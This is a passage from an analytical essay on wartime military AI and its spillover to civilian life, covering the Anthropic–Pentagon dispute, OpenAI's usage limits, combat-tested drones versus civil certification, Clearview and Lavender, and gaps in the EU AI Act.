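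The government's strongest argument is that an army that depends on a supplier's software has good reason to worry that the supplier's rules will interfere in combat. But the department could have addressed that worry by buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The supply chain label went further, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Other developers now know that they can lose civilian customers by refusing a military one.

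The dispute was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

### From banned customers to banned uses

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract still allows "all lawful purposes", wording close to what Anthropic had refused.

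The weapons clause covers only cases where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, the clause forbids less than Anthropic's exclusion did. OpenAI relies more on engineering. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, as Ukrainian drones often do near the target, but a model in a data centre could still choose the target earlier in the flight, while the link works. OpenAI's monitoring software and security-cleared staff might catch such a use, depending on how well they can see what the department is doing.

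After the deal, OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause. Wording added on 2 March bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, and addressed a gap that Amodei had described four days earlier. Public argument between the rivals may therefore have strengthened a limit that their dispute was also putting under pressure.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. DW, which counted seven companies, reported that Anthropic was missing because of the dispute.

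The leading companies have mostly replaced limits on who may use their models with limits on what those users may do. The newer limits are more precise but harder for outsiders to check, and a norm is hard to maintain if rivals and customers cannot tell when someone breaks it. Anyone could read OpenAI's old ban on its website, but Biddle (2026) needed a lawsuit to obtain the more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

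So far the companies have changed these terms for governments but not for the public. The danger to civilian users is indirect. If a large customer can insist on fewer built-in refusals, a developer might find it cheaper to build one permissive model for everyone than to maintain two.

### A combat record in place of a certificate

A certificate shows that an independent authority has checked a product against a published standard, which a seller's "combat-proven" label does not. Governments at war encourage evidence from combat. Test in Ukraine, a programme Brave1 launched in 2025, lets foreign developers try drones, robots and AI in conditions close to combat and get feedback directly from frontline users, according to CEPA.

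The table compares a new Ukrainian military drone under Resolution 489 with a civilian delivery drone in Europe or the United States.

| | Wartime drone | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Defence ministry, after selected units have used it | Aviation authority |
| Main question | Does it work as promised and solve a problem at the front? | Can it fly over these people at an acceptable risk? |
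| Evidence | Combat video, flight logs, intercepted radio traffic | Risk assessment, test flights, deliberate failures, maintenance and training plans |
| Losing the aircraft | Expected, and often the purpose | Must be rare |
| After a redesign | New version can reach units within weeks | Authority may have to approve the change |

In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Matternet M2, a small drone that carries medical samples, after nearly four years of evaluation. European regulators assess most delivery flights with a method that aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. A simple version of the calculation is

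deaths per flight hour = c × ρ × A

where c is the number of crashes per flight hour, ρ is the number of people per square metre and A is the area in which a falling drone would kill someone. Suppose a drone flies over a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre and would kill anyone within 10 square metres. Each crash would kill 0.05 people on average, so the drone may crash only once in 50,000 hours. A military drone that crashes on one 20-minute flight in fifty comes down about once in 17 hours, some 3,000 times too often. Roofs, parachutes and quieter routes would narrow the gap, but not by that much.

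Showing that a drone crashes no more than once per 50,000 hours takes about 150,000 hours without a crash, by the rule that a tester needs about 3/p trials to find a fault of probability p. Defenders of combat testing have a good argument here, because the more than 500,000 drones that Ukrainian units had ordered through Brave1 Market by June 2026 would fly about 167,000 hours if each flew for 20 minutes. No delivery start-up can match that. However, the hours come from many models whose makers keep redesigning them, and crashes caused by faults are hard to identify in the records of drones that are meant to crash.

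War exposes some failures sooner than a laboratory would, as it did with Skydio's radios. But soldiers report the faults that stop them from doing their job, and the armed forces have less reason to count near misses with bystanders. When NPR watched The Fourth Law test its attack drone outside Kyiv, an employee drove a car down a road, the pilot locked on to it and let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. The test succeeded because the drone reached an occupied car, a result that a delivery company would have to report as a serious failure.

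A combat record is unlikely to replace an aircraft's certificate, because aviation authorities ask for their own evidence. Buyers of software have less protection. A railway company buying a detector to watch its fences may have no certificate to ask for, and may be reassured by the claim that the detector is "combat-proven". A careful company would ask for the detector's false alarm rate on the company's own fences.

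### Battlefield systems used on civilians

Facial recognition in Ukraine is often the first example given of wartime surveillance that might outlast a war. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of pictures it copied from websites without asking the people in them. In March 2022 it gave Ukraine free access, and officials used the tool to identify dead Russian soldiers, check people at checkpoints and look for abducted children. By November 2023, according to TIME magazine, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had used it to help identify over 230,000 Russians who took part in the invasion.

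American police forces were using Clearview's tool before the war, and Ukraine gave the company a sympathetic example to advertise. European regulators did not drop their objections after Ukraine adopted the tool, and limits in Europe became stricter during the war. France fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Since February 2025 the EU has also banned anyone from building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It is less clear what Ukraine will do when martial law ends, because its police will by then have years of practice with the tool.

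In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli army system called Lavender had scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although checks had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, it would have marked up to 3,700 people by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

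If the reporting is right, the army acted on a score that would be too unreliable for far less serious decisions. EU law bars police from using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. That rule still applies, but companies and officers with experience of such systems could later offer them to police forces in countries without such a rule.

By contrast, Microsoft applied its ordinary commercial terms to an army at war when it acted against Unit 8200. In August 2025 the Guardian, *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company checked its own business records without opening the customer's files, found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, and on 25 September cut off some of the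 unit's storage and AI services.

The limit had a modest practical effect. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already begun moving the recordings elsewhere. Google supplies Israel's military with AI tools under a contract called Project Nimbus, as Biddle describes. A supplier can end its own involvement, but a customer with several suppliers loses little unless the others adopt the same limit.

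In a milder, domestic plan, the UK government wants the fibre-optic pilot, which uses Ukrainian data, to guard bases against both "protestors and hostile actors". Bases do need guarding. In June 2025 activists from the group Palestine Action broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air base in Oxfordshire, and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft. Any landowner may try to detect trespassers, and a buried cable that senses footsteps cannot identify who made them.

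Grouping protesters with spies is a problem because the cable would pick up both, and protesters, unlike spies, may have every right to stand outside the fence. People also protest at airports and energy plants, where the government may later install the system. Linked to cameras, it could help build a record of who attends demonstrations. The announcement set no rules on how far outside a fence the system may listen, how long operators may keep the recordings or whether police may have them. Such rules would be easy to write now and much harder to add once dozens of sites had the equipment.

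### Where the military exemption ends

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, not on who made the system. If a company sells a military detector to a railway, or an army lends it to police, the Act applies to the new use, even if that use is temporary. The Act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

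A company might train a detector of people on thermal footage from Avengers Labs. The Act does not apply to the detector's use at the front. If the company adapts it to help border guards find people crossing at night, the new product may count as high-risk, a category that includes many uses in border control, policing and critical infrastructure. If so, the company would have to manage risks, keep technical records, let people override the system and show that its training data was relevant and sufficiently representative. It could struggle to show this about the footage, which it cannot take off the platform, and it may know little about where soldiers filmed it. It would probably need new civilian data.

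These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as policing and borders, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Delivery drones fall mainly under aviation law. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on sale when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their makers change the design significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by a later deadline regardless. A company that adapts a battlefield detector in 2027 therefore has an advantage over one that starts in 2029.

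The European Commission proposed the postponement to ease the burden on companies and because technical standards were late, not because of war. But it leaves a gap in the rules while Ukraine is opening its data to foreign developers and allowing more exports. The Act's bans, such as the one on scraping facial images, still apply, as do data protection and product safety laws.

The national security exemption is a more lasting weakness. A government could describe the surveillance of a protest as national security work and claim that the Act does not cover it. Governments reply that intelligence systems cannot go through the same public paperwork as hiring software. That is a good reason to keep details of particular systems secret, but it does not justify exempting them from independent checks.

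International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

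The timetable is slow compared with the technology. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR. Even a strong text would regulate only weapons, leaving facial recognition, phone surveillance and fibre-optic sensors to national law. Its main value for civilian AI might be a workable definition of human control, which engineers who build ambulances or power grids also need.

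### Limits on a country under attack

Ukraine's supporters object to such limits on moral grounds. They argue that a limit that stops the defender but not the invader may protect nobody, because the people it was meant to protect then live under the invader's rules. Russia also uses AI-guided drones, and a Californian company declining a contract would not stop it. Azhnyuk told NPR that any tool since fire can do good or harm and that people decide which. CEPA argues more carefully that unsettled questions about accountability and human control are a reason to write robust rules while armies are fielding the technology, not to hold it back.

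The argument is strong for drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. Jamming makes them necessary, and few of the limits discussed here restrict them. Ukraine's drones run small detectors built from public software, so OpenAI's policies hardly affect them, and Amodei explicitly left weapons like them out of his exclusions. Most disputes over company limits have concerned the United States, which was not defending its territory against an invasion.

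The wartime case for loosening limits on AI is much weaker for domestic surveillance. A face search tool that helps guards stop saboteurs in 2022 can also help officials find critics in 2032, when there may no longer be an invasion to justify it. Ukraine's constitution already treats some wartime powers as temporary, and parliament must vote every few months to extend martial law. Governments could also set end dates for wartime face databases and for any agreement that lets police use military data, so that anyone who wanted to keep them in peacetime would have to justify it.
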